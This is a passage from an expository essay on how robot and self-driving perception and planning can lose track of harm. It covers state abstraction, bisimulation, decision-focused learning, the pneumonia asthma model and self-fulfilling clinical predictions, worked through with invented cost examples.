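A4D's eight original affordances are containable, graspable, liftable, movable, openable, rollable, stackable and supportable, none of which describes a harm. Gibson's idea was broader and included harms, such as the fall that a cliff edge makes possible. But research on robot arms mostly concerns useful actions and measures how often they succeed, so a robot that breaks a glass while completing its task may still get a full score.

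Driving research has more often measured harm. Sauer and colleagues reported the distance between collisions, and their car completed most journeys but still hit a pedestrian every 6.7 kilometres. Simulation makes such counts possible because nobody gets hurt. In 10% of their training episodes, they also provoked rear-end collisions to give the network examples.

Some unsafe actions are physically easy. The lane beside a loading school bus is usually empty and paved, so an occupancy grid or a model trained on bumps would mark it as drivable. To keep the car out of that lane, the system also needs a rule about school buses or a prediction of where people may appear.

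Ye, Sandoval and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Affordances for Safe Exploration in Robotic Scenarios*, use affordances to help a simulated robot arm avoid unsafe actions while it learns to wipe a table. There is a cup on the table, and wiping without moving it first is likely to break it. The arm learns by trial and error, earning a reward of 1 for a clean table and losing 1 for a failure and 0.01 for any other step. When it tries actions at random, it avoids those that a list of affordances marks as leading to failure. On a table with six cells in a row, the arm never mastered the task in 100,000 steps without the list, but reached an average reward of 0.75 with it.

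Ye and colleagues generated the flags artificially, with an accuracy of 90%, so the arm did not have to learn which actions were dangerous. They also reported the average reward instead of the number of broken cups, and the same average can result from slowness or from failures. An average of 0.75 could mean that the arm always succeeds after about 25 steps, or that it usually succeeds after about 12 steps but fails in 7% of attempts.

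Their reward also gives the same penalty of 1 for breaking the cup and for trying to wipe the table while holding the cup, which doesn't work. An arm trained this way has no reason to prefer an impossible but harmless action to a harmful one. Recording the two failures separately would let a designer penalize breaking the cup much more heavily.

Khetarpal and colleagues' definition also lets a designer account for harm by ruling it out in the intent. "The table is clean and the cup is unbroken" is stricter than "the table is clean", and fewer actions achieve it. But the designer has to think of the cup in advance, and the system has to be able to tell whether the cup broke. Khetarpal and colleagues leave to future work the long-term side effects of actions that match no intent.

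## Representations that keep only what decisions need

People still decide what an affordance model should report, such as whether an object is movable. A more radical approach based on consequences leaves that choice to the system. Engineers specify only the task's costs or rewards, and the system learns whichever distinctions improve its decisions and drops the rest.

Suppose a car is approaching a child, a rock or an empty paper bag, with a lorry close behind. Braking carries a penalty of 20 whatever the object is, because the lorry might hit the car. As before, the numbers are invented.

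| | Brake | Continue |
|---|---|---|
| Child | 20 | 500 |
| Rock | 20 | 100 |
| Paper bag | 20 | 0 |

The car should brake for the child and the rock but continue for the bag. A network trained only to choose the correct action needs only two internal descriptions, one for each action. Nothing in its training rewards distinguishing a child from a rock.

### Five ways to merge situations

A state abstraction is a rule for treating different situations as the same when making decisions. In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman summarise their 2006 classification of such rules. The classification's five levels differ in what two situations must have in common before a rule may merge them.

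The table lists the levels from finest to coarsest. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and Q-learning is a standard method that estimates the value of each action by trial and error. The second column applies the levels to the example, assuming each encounter ends after one action.

| What merged situations share | Child and rock | Does planning find the best policy? | Does Q-learning? |
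|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards and next situations for every action | Separate | Yes | Yes |
| Value of every action under every policy | Separate | Yes | Yes |
| Value of every action, if all later choices are the best ones | Separate | Yes | Yes |
| Best action and its value | Merged | Yes | Yes, but its estimates may never settle |
| Best action only | Merged | Not always | Not always |

The failure at the coarsest level is surprising, because a rule that preserves the best action in every situation can still represent the best policy. But the system has to find that policy first. Suppose a car can take either of two streets, and driving slowly is the best action in both. The first street passes a school at closing time, so driving slowly there still has an expected cost of 10. Driving slowly in the second street has an expected cost of 2, but getting there takes a detour that costs 1. The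 second street is better because its total expected cost is 3, compared with 10 for the first.

The coarsest rule merges the two streets because they share a best action. The car then has a single cost estimate, v, for both. The school street appears to cost v and the other v + 1, so the car always drives past the school. More experience doesn't help, because after enough trips v rises to 10 and the detour appears to cost 11. Preserving the best action's value as well would keep the streets separate and solve the problem. Walsh and colleagues note that policy search may still work, since it compares whole policies by their resulting costs, which are 10 for one and 3 for the other.

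Coarser rules can greatly reduce the number of situations an agent must distinguish. In a small example grid world from Walsh and colleagues, each situation has a position (X and Y), a colour and a counter. The agent can waste a move by raising the colour or the counter. The penalty for raising the counter is always 1, but the penalty for raising the colour grows with its current value. A rule that preserves the value of every action must therefore keep the colour, even though the agent should never raise it. A rule that preserves only the best action and its value can drop both the colour and the counter. If each has 100 possible values, the number of combinations at each position falls from 10,000 to 100 with the first rule and to 1 with the second. The coarsest rule also drops Y, but standard planning with X alone then produces a poor policy in new worlds of the same kind.

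The third level can be enough to make a hard problem manageable. *Learning Manipulation Skills Via Hierarchical Spatial Attention* (2019) describes a robot that narrows its view in steps before it moves, and shows that this preserves the best achievable value of every action. A version without the abstraction quickly ran out of memory.

For safety, the important boundary is between the third level and the fourth. The system still has information about how bad each wrong action would be above this boundary, but may lose it below. The loss doesn't matter as long as the best action is available and the car takes it.

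### Ignoring the background

Exact rules of this kind are of little use on a real road. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) point out in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* that such rules cannot merge any situations when no two are exactly alike. Researchers therefore use approximate versions, which place similar situations close together.

The best-known approximate version starts from bisimulation, an example of the finest level in the table. Two situations are bisimilar if every action brings the same immediate reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to each group of bisimilar situations. The bisimulation metric turns this yes-or-no test into a distance:

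d(s₁, s₂) = max over a of { (1 − c) × |R(s₁, a) − R(s₂, a)| + c × W(next situations) }

R is the reward, and c is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future counts. W is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of next situations. It measures how much probability has to move, and how far as measured by d, to turn one distribution into the other. If c is 0.5 and each encounter ends after one action, the child and the rock are 0.5 × 400 = 200 apart, and the rock and the bag are 50 apart.

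In *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020) used this idea to train an encoder, a network that compresses camera images into a short list of numbers called a code. Many encoders learn by reconstructing the image from the code, which forces them to record clouds and buildings. Zhang and colleagues instead trained theirs so that the distance between two codes matches the difference in reward plus the discounted distance between the predicted next codes.

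The researchers first tested the bisimulation method on simulated bodies that learn from images how to move, such as a two-legged walker. With a plain background, a reconstruction-based method generally did best. When the researchers put moving circles and then ordinary videos behind the body, the competing methods got worse, and with videos the bisimulation method did substantially better than the rest. An encoder trained with circles in the background also worked when videos replaced them.

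The second test was 50 seconds of simulated motorway driving among 20 other vehicles. The table compares the method with an agent that learned directly from pixels and with DeepMDP, an earlier method that also learns a compact representation.

| | Pixels | DeepMDP | Bisimulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes (100 m) | 12% | 17% | 24% |
| Average distance | 123 m | 107 m | 179 m |
| Crash intensity | 4,604 | 1,958 | 2,673 |

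The bisimulation agent drove farthest, 68% farther than the DeepMDP agent, but it crashed harder, and neither was close to safe. If crash intensity is a total for each drive, the bisimulation agent's was lower per metre.

The reward explains part of this. Each step earned the metres driven along the road, minus 0.0001 times the impulse of any collision in newton-seconds, minus the steering angle on a scale from 0 to 1. A 1,500-kilogram car that hits a wall at 10 metres per second and stops receives an impulse of 15,000 newton-seconds. This subtracts 1.5 from the reward, equal to 1.5 metres of progress, though the car also makes no progress while it is stuck. Full steering for two steps, a tenth of a second, subtracts 2. The test included no pedestrians, but hitting a 30-kilogram child at the same speed would produce an impulse of roughly 300 newton-seconds and lower the reward by 0.03. Training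 on this reward would therefore do almost nothing to make a representation register a child. Zhang and colleagues chose the formula only to compare representations, and it was adequate for that. In a real car, the perception system could fail to register anything the reward leaves out.

### How the practical method merges more

The encoder also departs from the formal definition. The metric takes the maximum over all actions, which is hard to compute from images, so Zhang and colleagues compare only the rewards of the actions the agent takes. An agent that has learned to brake for both the child and the rock receives a penalty of 20 each time. The distance between child and rock is then 0 instead of 200, which moves the method from the finest level towards the coarser ones.

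It can even merge situations that call for different actions. If braking is best in one and turning is best in the other, and both actions incur a penalty of 20 and end the encounter, the distance between the situations is also 0. Zhang and colleagues train the encoder partly on the errors in the agent's value estimates, which may keep such situations apart. An agent that still experiments will also sometimes drive on and receive different penalties for the two objects, but a car on a public road can't safely learn the difference this way.

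Rewards that rarely vary cause a related problem. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (2021) notes that in many real tasks the reward is nearly always zero or constant. The same would be true of a fleet's driving records, since almost every trip ends without a collision. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) describes an alternative that keeps whatever is relevant to what the agent can control, whether or not it affects the reward. This method does not depend on rare penalties, but it might also leave out the movement of a child running into the road, since a car has little control over that.

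### Models judged by their use

Some systems plan with a learned model that predicts what each action will lead to. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such a model needs to be right only about what planning uses. Planning repeatedly updates the estimated value of each situation s:

new value of s = expected reward + γ × expected value of the next situation

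Here γ is the discount factor. Given a set of policies and a set of value functions, two models are value equivalent if they produce the same updates for every pair of a policy and a value function from those sets.

Suppose a scrape against a wall leaves a car with either a scratched bumper, valued at −10, or a broken headlight, valued at −30, with equal probability. A model that always predicts a dented door, valued at −20, is wrong every time. But the true expected value is also −20, so the planner makes the same decisions as it would with the true model. If the owner later decides that a broken headlight is worth −100, because the car can no longer drive at night, the true expected value falls to −55 while the model's stays at −20.

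Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of equivalent models can shrink but never grow as policies and value functions are added. With enough of both, only the true model is left. A designer can therefore decide how much a model may leave out by listing the policies and value functions it must work for. If the listed policies only ever brake or continue, for example, a model can predict anything about swerving and still count as equivalent.

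In three simple simulated tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, Grimm and colleagues compared value-equivalent models with models trained to predict the next situation as accurately as possible. Agents that planned with the value-equivalent models mostly did better, especially when the models were too small to represent everything.

MuZero, a DeepMind system that learned chess, Go and video games without being given the rules, is the best-known application. Its model uses an internal representation to predict rewards, values and good moves, so it never has to predict what the board or screen will look like. Grimm and colleagues suggest that MuZero did better than similar systems because its training covers many policies and many value functions, but they did not test this explanation. Engineers building a car also can't rely on having a complete list of possible actions from the start,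 as they could for a game.

### Training on regret

Decision-focused learning applies the same idea to a single choice. The usual approach is to predict the cost of each action as accurately as possible and then take the cheapest. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, propose training the predictor on the cost of the resulting decision instead:

regret = cᵀw*(ĉ) − z*(c)

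The vector c contains the true costs and ĉ the predicted ones. The decision w*(ĉ) has the lowest predicted cost, and z*(c) is the lowest true cost that any decision can achieve.

For the child, the true costs of braking and continuing are 20 and 500. Predictions of 19 and 21 greatly underestimate the cost of continuing, but the car still brakes, so the regret is 0. For the bag, the true costs are 20 and 0. Predictions of 20 and 21 are much closer, but the car brakes needlessly, so the regret is 20.

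Elmachtoub and Grigas illustrate this with a choice between two routes whose costs depend nonlinearly on one measurement. They fit a straight line to each route's costs, using 20 data points. Ordinary regression produces lines that follow the data closely but cross in the wrong place, so the driver takes the wrong route over a range of measurements. The lines with the lowest regret fit the data very poorly, but they cross in the right place, so the driver takes the correct route at all 20 points.

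Training on regret directly is difficult. A small change in a prediction rarely changes the decision, so the slope of the regret is zero almost everywhere, as the survey *Decision-Focused Learning* (2023) explains. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore train on a substitute, SPO+, which is never smaller than the regret and has a usable slope. With two actions it reduces to

SPO+ = max(0, true gap − 2 × predicted gap)

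where the gap is the cost of the worse action minus the cost of the better one. For the child, the true gap is 480. The predictions of 19 and 21 have a gap of only 2, so the loss is 476 although the decision is right. It reaches zero once the predicted gap is at least 240. SPO+ therefore preserves some information about how bad the wrong action is, which regret alone does not.

Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that, given full knowledge of the probabilities, minimising SPO+ also minimises regret. The main conditions are that the costs vary continuously and symmetrically around their average. Accident costs are not symmetric, since they are usually nothing and occasionally enormous. Take the earlier object that is a bag with a probability of 97% and a child with a probability of 3%, where a miss costs 500 and a needless stop costs 1. If h is the predicted extra cost of driving on, the average loss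 is

0.03 × max(0, 500 − 2h) + 0.97 × max(0, 1 + 2h)

This is smallest at h = −0.5, so the car drives on, although braking has a much lower expected cost. Ordinary regression, which does not take the decision into account, predicts the average extra cost, 0.03 × 500 − 0.97 × 1 = 14.03, so the car brakes. In this case the loss designed for decisions leads to the wrong action because its minimum is determined by the more common outcome.

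This weakness need not appear in every problem with unequal costs. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (2021) reports that SPO+ compares favourably with standard prediction losses on classification with unequal costs. But *Managing Solution Stability in Decision-Focused Learning with Cost Regularization* (2026) identifies another way that training can lose information about costs. If the predicted costs become much larger than the true ones, the training signal depends only on whether the system's decision differs from the best one. The system then learns to imitate good decisions without learning the costs of the alternatives, much as happens with the coarsest state abstraction.

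### When ordinary prediction wins

Minimising regret directly, even where that is possible, isn't always the best way to reduce it. *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) compares this approach with predicting first and optimising afterwards. In its simplest example, the model only has to learn the threshold at which the better action changes. With n data points, the regret from predicting first with ordinary regression falls in proportion to 1/n, while the regret from direct training falls roughly as 1/n^(2/3). A thousand times as much data would therefore cut regret by a factor of 1,000 with ordinary regression and about 100 with direct training.

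Regression learns faster because it uses the size of every observed cost. Direct training depends only on which decisions had the lowest total cost, so it can't distinguish between two thresholds that lie between the same neighbouring data points. Hu and colleagues prove a similar advantage for a broad class of problems with linear costs, provided that the model can represent the true relationship and near-ties between decisions are not too common.

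They also tested what happens when the model is wrong. The task was to find the path with the lowest total weight across a grid with 40 edges. The edge weights depended on five measurements through a fifth-degree polynomial. They trained on 50 to 1,000 examples and used SPO+ as the decision-focused method.

| Model | Lower regret |
|---|---|
| Correct polynomial | Ordinary prediction |
| Straight lines (wrong) | SPO+ |
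| Flexible, approximately right | Ordinary prediction |

SPO+ reduced the harm from using an ill-fitting linear model, but the resulting decisions could still be poor. A flexible model trained in the ordinary way, for prediction accuracy, had almost as little regret as the correct polynomial.

*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to nonlinear problems, such as how much stock a shop should order. With a well-specified model and enough data, ordinary estimation is no more likely than integrated training to exceed any given level of regret. This is because regret grows roughly with the square of the errors in the model's parameters, and maximum likelihood, the standard method of estimation, makes those errors as small as possible in large samples. With a misspecified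 model, the order reverses. Elmachtoub also co-invented SPO+, so the result favoring ordinary estimation comes partly from a developer of integrated training.

No camera network models streets exactly, so strictly speaking every perception system is misspecified. But large networks resemble the flexible model more than the linear ones, which favours ordinary prediction for common objects with plenty of data. Training on decisions looks more promising for a small network with little spare capacity. Similarly, in Finocchiaro and colleagues' experiments, cost-sensitive training helped a linear classifier more than a four-layer network. None of the experiments by Hu or Elmachtoub and their colleagues used images, so applying their results to cameras is an extrapolation.

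Recent work also uses decisions to choose which data to learn from. In the tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning*, Liu (2026) argues that collecting examples wherever predictions are most uncertain suits decision problems poorly. A car's perception system may be very uncertain whether an object is a rock or a tree stump, but if the car should brake for both, more examples won't improve its choice. *Decision-Focused Sequential Experimental Design* (2026) proves that collecting data with the decision in mind has a statistical advantage under specific assumptions about the noise. Corso and colleagues similarly chose training images by risk.

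### Adding a third action

Suppose engineers now give the car with the lorry behind it a third option, swerving onto the verge. This avoids the danger from the lorry but causes a glancing contact with the object. The penalty for swerving is 300 if the object is a child, 5 if it is a rock and 2 if it is a bag. The best actions are now to brake for the child, swerve for the rock and continue for the bag.

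A representation that merged the child and the rock can't support this choice. The planner receives "child or rock" and has to pick one action for both. If a share p of these objects are children, the expected cost of swerving is

300 × p + 5 × (1 − p)

which is less than the 20 for braking whenever p is below about 5%. If 2% are children, swerving has an expected cost of 10.9, so a planner that minimises expected cost swerves every time and hits every child. If it could tell the two apart, the average cost would be 5.3 and it would hit no children. The engineers could forbid swerving for the merged group, but then the car would brake for every rock with the lorry behind it, as it did before the new option existed.

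Better planning can't fix this, because the planner's input no longer distinguishes a child from a rock. The engineers have to notice the problem, even though every test of braking and continuing would still give perfect results, and then retrain the perception system. The problem could also appear without any new hardware or software, for example if ice makes braking useless and the car has to choose the least bad of the remaining actions.

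A finer state abstraction gives some protection. At the third level and above, the child and the rock stay separate because continuing costs 500 for one and 100 for the other. But if the designer assigns a cost of 500 to every collision, the two rows become identical, and in this one-step example even the finest level merges them. Zhang and colleagues present a similar merger as a success. Their motorway encoder gave similar codes to scenes with an obstacle on the right, whether it was a dark wall, a bright car or a truck, because the difference did not matter for the task, though it would if the car had to choose which obstacle to hit.

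Under their theory, a representation can be reused for a new reward if everything that affects the new reward also affected the old one. An encoder trained while the walker learned to walk also worked for standing and running, but Zhang and colleagues expect it to fail for picking up objects, because objects had no effect on the reward for walking. Similarly, whether an object is alive or made of stone affects how harmful a glancing contact is, but it never affected which of the two original actions was best.

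One precaution is to train for more tasks than the car currently has. Walsh and colleagues' method solves several sample tasks, records which features matter in each, and keeps any feature that matters in at least one. If a single sample task had allowed swerving, the method would have kept the difference between child and rock. *DT²* (2026) similarly trains a simulation model to rank a whole set of candidate policies correctly, instead of only making the best one score well. Both methods depend on someone including the right task or policy. Walsh and colleagues acknowledge that with few sample tasks, or an unusual new task, the retained features may not be enough.

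## When an accurate outcome prediction recommends harm

A system that learns consequences instead of categories has to learn them from records, which depend on how people acted. Drivers nearly always slow down outside a school when it lets out, so few collisions happen there. A network trained to predict collisions from camera images would correctly predict a low risk on that street. If a planner maintained the car's speed because the predicted risk was low, it would remove the caution that had kept the risk low.

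The network has learned the probability of a collision given what the camera shows, with drivers behaving as usual. The planner needs the probability of a collision if the car takes a particular action. The recorded probability is an average over the actions that drivers chose:

P(collision given x) = sum over a of P(a given x) × P(collision given x and a)

Suppose 99% of drivers slow down and have one collision per million trips, while the other 1% keep their speed and have 50 per million. The average recorded risk is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 50, or about 1.5 collisions per million trips. That average is an accurate forecast for the street as a whole, but driving through at full speed is more than 30 times as dangerous as it indicates.

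### The patients who looked safe to send home

The best-known case of this problem comes from medicine. In the mid-1990s, a US research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived.

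A less accurate model in the same project consisted of readable rules. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor, but according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the project's doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. People with asthma also tend to seek care sooner (Caruana, 2017).

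Invented numbers show why the rule was dangerous:

| | Die if treated as usual | Die if sent home |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 5% | 25% |
| No asthma | 10% | 12% |

A model trained on hospital records learns only the middle column, so a hospital short of beds that relied on it would send the asthmatics home first. That would cause 20 extra deaths per 100 patients, whereas sending the others home would cause 2 per 100.

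*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight models on 14,199 patients, all inpatients. The researchers knew that their data had this kind of gap. They stated that using the predictions required assuming that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home, an assumption that fails for asthmatics.

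Penalizing one kind of error more than the other doesn't fix this problem. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) used the same patients and varied the penalty for giving a "low risk" label to someone who died. When both errors carried the same penalty, 422 of the 451 patients who died in the test set got that label. When the penalty for this error was 30 times that for the opposite one, only 15 did. But a higher penalty only makes the model stricter about the risk of dying in hospital, so patients whose recorded risk is low because of intensive care would tend to be among the last to lose the "low risk" label.

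The project's members decided not to use the neural networks on patients. They knew how to remove the asthma pattern, for example by retraining without asthmatics, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Pregnant women might also receive especially intensive treatment, which might lead a network to associate pregnancy with lower risk. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but a person could find its weight for asthma and change it.

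Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model that adds up a separate risk curve for each feature and for a few pairs of features. Its AUC on the 14,199 patients was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.846 of a random forest, which is much harder to read. It learned the asthma pattern again. It also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, which nobody had noticed in the original project. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more intensive care.

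A doctor can set the model's asthma curve to zero or make it raise the predicted risk, but hospital records don't show how large the increase should be. The edited model would probably also score worse on test data from the same hospitals, where the pattern is real.

### A harmful model can become more accurate

Checking a model's accuracy after hospitals start using it may not reveal that it harms patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) calls a model harmful if its use worsens the outcome for some group of patients, and self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment. The paper proves that a model can be both.

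Their example is a hypothetical medical centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The centre predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and treats only patients with good prospects. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The table shows how many patients survive in a version with invented numbers, where the centre has 100 patients with each kind of tumour.

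| | Treat everyone (old policy) | Treat only slow-growing | Treat only fast-growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing tumour | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| AUC for survival | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.60 |

The model learned from outcomes under the old policy, so it predicts survival rates of 60% for slow-growing tumours and 40% for fast-growing ones. With a cut-off of 50%, the centre stops treating fast-growing tumours and 20 more patients die. With only two groups, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours and the share of deaths that were in patients with fast-growing ones. It rises from (60/100 + 60/100)/2 to (60/80 + 80/120)/2 because the groups' outcomes are now further apart. Treating only fast-growing tumours would have avoided as many treatments without any extra deaths, but the AUC would not have improved.

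The proof covers a simple setting in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature that splits patients into two groups, doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, the new policy treats only one group, and the mix of patients stays the same. If the treatment harms neither group and no outcome is certain, giving it only to patients with good prospects never lowers the AUC. The policy is harmful if it takes the treatment away from a group that benefited from it.

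In simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues, the AUC of some harmful models rose by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects. The simulations used no patient records, so they don't show how often such models occur in hospitals. The pneumonia case falls outside the theorem because doctors were already treating asthmatics differently.

A useful model can look worse for the same reason. Suppose 30 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients have heart attacks. Based on a model's predictions, doctors then give the high-risk group a drug that halves its heart attacks to 15. The model's AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56. If a hospital withdrew the model because of this drop, the high-risk group would have 15 more heart attacks.

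Calibration is more informative here. In the radiotherapy example, the model still predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after its introduction, it either changed no treatments or changed them only where treatment had no effect on the predicted outcome. They call such a model useless for treatment decisions, which seems too strong. Treating only fast-growing tumours leaves survival unchanged, but it spares 100 patients the side effects, which was the centre's aim.

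Updating the model, the usual response to poor calibration, could make matters worse. The updated model would predict 20% survival for fast-growing tumours, which would look like an even better reason to withhold treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar loop for ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If a hospital refuses ECMO to patients with a predicted survival below 10%, it may not notice improvements in the technology because nobody in that group receives it.

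### Actions without a record

A car that always brakes for children likewise collects no data on what happens when it doesn't brake. Similar gaps in data affect driving world models, which generate a video of the next few seconds for a path the car might take. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested two of them, Vista and GEM, on 100 dashcam scenes that ended in a crash. Each model received an image from half a second before the collision and the car's actual path. Vista generated a collision in 9% of the scenes and GEM in 12%. In nearly two-thirds of the scenes, the car left the given path or the gap to the other vehicle stopped closing. Sometimes the other vehicle vanished. The models had learned from recordings in which nearly every dangerous moment ended safely.

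A new model, trained partly on 6,194 clips of real crashes, generated a collision in 86% of the scenes. It also generated collisions in 8% of uneventful clips from the same collection, compared with 2% for the other two models. On ordinary city driving data, no model exceeded 1%.

The difference between a false-alarm rate of 8% and one of 1% matters because crashes are rare. If one moment in 10,000 precedes a crash, the model raises about 930 false alarms for every crash it correctly predicts at the 8% rate, and about 116 at the 1% rate. If a miss is 500 times as bad as a needless stop, braking for every predicted collision is worthwhile only at the lower rate.

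The researchers also drove a van towards a pedestrian dummy on a cart in six low-speed trials. Once the dummy had started to cross, the new model preferred braking at all 30 moments tested, compared with 30% of them for Vista. Before the crossing, the new model preferred unnecessary braking at 3 of 30 moments, all just before the dummy moved. The human driver's choice counted as correct, so these trials tested agreement with a careful driver and not what would have happened if the driver had chosen the other action.

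Engineers can simulate hazards that nobody has filmed. *ReSim* (2025) adds dangerous driving from a simulator to recordings of safe human driving. Such data are only as good as the simulator's model of the hazard. If simulated floodwater is just a shiny road surface, a car will learn that floods are harmless, and more simulated trips will make the network more confident of this. *SAFER* (2026) trains its risk predictor on staged failures and adds a constraint that braking must not raise the predicted risk. That constraint is usually sensible, but wrong for the car with a lorry close behind it.

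Off-road robots have the same gap in their data, so *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (2026) treats ground that no vehicle has crossed as unlabelled instead of impassable.

### Finding out what an action does

A randomised trial gives the most direct evidence of an action's effect. Cooper and colleagues ruled out sending randomly chosen pneumonia patients home, because some severely ill patients would have fared better in hospital. They suggested giving randomly chosen doctors access to the model instead, and van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the same kind of trial. Such a trial measures the effect of offering the model, including how often doctors follow its advice. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) argues that any such evaluation has to specify whether doctors must follow the advice or may overrule it, because these are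 different policies.

*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at two Swedish ambulance centres, covering 1,245 situations in which several lower-priority patients were waiting for an ambulance. The software randomly showed or hid which patient had the highest predicted risk. The first ambulance went to the patient with the worst vital signs in 68.3% of situations with the prediction shown and 62.5% with it hidden. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio was 1.00 to 1.63, so the true benefit may be close to zero, and the trial ended before reaching its planned 1,500 situations.

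The trial's main measure was also how sick patients were, and the sickest patients may not be the ones who would gain most from a faster ambulance. A ten-minute wait may do little harm to a very ill patient but a lot to a less ill one. The trial therefore suggests that the predictions improved the ranking of patients, but it doesn't establish that they improved anyone's health.

Without a trial, researchers can train a separate model of the outcome under each action and compare the predictions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains the main assumption, which is that among people who look the same in the data, the choice of action was as good as random. The assumption fails if doctors acted on something they didn't record, such as how ill a patient looked. The data must also contain both actions for each kind of patient. If every asthmatic went to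 intensive care, the records can't show what would have happened at home. Adding outpatients helps only partly, because they are mostly people doctors considered well enough to go home.

*Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (2026) points out that ordinary prediction is enough when decision-makers already know how their decision changes the outcome. Braking is often such a case. Engineers can calculate stopping distance from physics, so the planner mainly needs information about what is ahead.

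A robot can also try unfamiliar actions in small, controlled steps. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) keeps several models of how the robot might respond and requires its behaviour to be safe under all of them. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) collects data where the uncertainty is large, which rules out some possible models and can widen the range of actions known to be safe. Both papers prove safety with high probability, under assumptions about how the robot behaves. If none of the models resembles the real robot, behaviour that is safe under all of them may still be unsafe in practice. A car could learn how ice affects its brakes by braking gently in an empty car park, but it cannot safely learn by trial what happens when it hits a child.

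For an action like that, the system can abstain. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) lets a learner decline to recommend a treatment and scores each abstention as the average outcome of the two options plus a small bonus. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses several networks to predict the result of each robot movement and treats strong disagreement among their predictions as a failure to avoid. A fallback controller then steers the robot towards situations it knows. In tests that included removing blocks from a Jenga tower with a robot arm, the method prevented failures that the training data covered poorly.

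Seo and colleagues set the disagreement threshold using recordings of familiar movements. This limits how often the system rejects a familiar movement, but it doesn't guarantee that it will detect every unfamiliar one. Networks trained on the same records can also agree on a wrong prediction. *When World Models Lie* (2026) makes the robot more cautious when its predictions turn out to be wrong, which helps only if a small error comes before a serious one.

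A hospital that abstains can admit the patient, but a car with an unfamiliar object ahead and a lorry close behind may have no safe default. Its planner then has to choose using whatever information the perception system provides about the object.

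## What named categories still provide

A perception system that reports probabilities for "child", "rock" and "bag" gives the planner more information than one trained only to separate "brake" from "continue". The car with a lorry close behind gained the option of swerving after its network had learned to treat a child and a rock alike. With named categories, its engineers could add the costs of swerving to the cost table without retraining the network, provided its probabilities were good enough for a table that didn't exist during training. If an object has a 90% chance of being a child and a 10% chance of being a rock, swerving has an expected cost of about 270 and braking has a cost of 20, so the car brakes.

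### One predictor for many cost tables

True probabilities would work for every cost table, but a network only approximates them. As with Finocchiaro and colleagues' linear models, an approximation that works for one cost ratio can fail for another, even after engineers move the threshold. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) proposes a kind of predictor that avoids this problem.

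An omnipredictor is a single predictor f that works for a whole class of losses. For each loss ℓ in the class, a simple function k_ℓ turns the predicted probability into an action, without another look at the data, so that

expected loss of k_ℓ(f(x)) ≤ lowest expected loss of any rule in C + ε

C is a set of competing rules chosen in advance, and ε is a small tolerance. For the child and the plastic bag, k_ℓ is the braking threshold. The omnipredictor does almost as well as the best rule in C for the loss ℓ, even if engineers choose that loss years later.

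Gopalan and colleagues achieve this through multicalibration, which requires probabilities to be calibrated both overall and within many overlapping groups, such as objects seen at night or objects less than a metre tall. If a rule in C can still pick out the children among objects all given a probability of 3%, the algorithm uses that rule to refine the predictions. Once no such rule is left, no rule in C would improve decisions much under any convex loss that doesn't change too steeply, which covers fixed penalties for misses and false alarms. The algorithm only needs a way to find rules slightly better than guessing whenever C contains a reasonably good one.

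The omnipredictor's guarantee is relative to the rules in C, so if none of them distinguishes a child from a bag in fog, the omnipredictor may not either. Gopalan and colleagues also show that multicalibration isn't always enough for non-convex losses.

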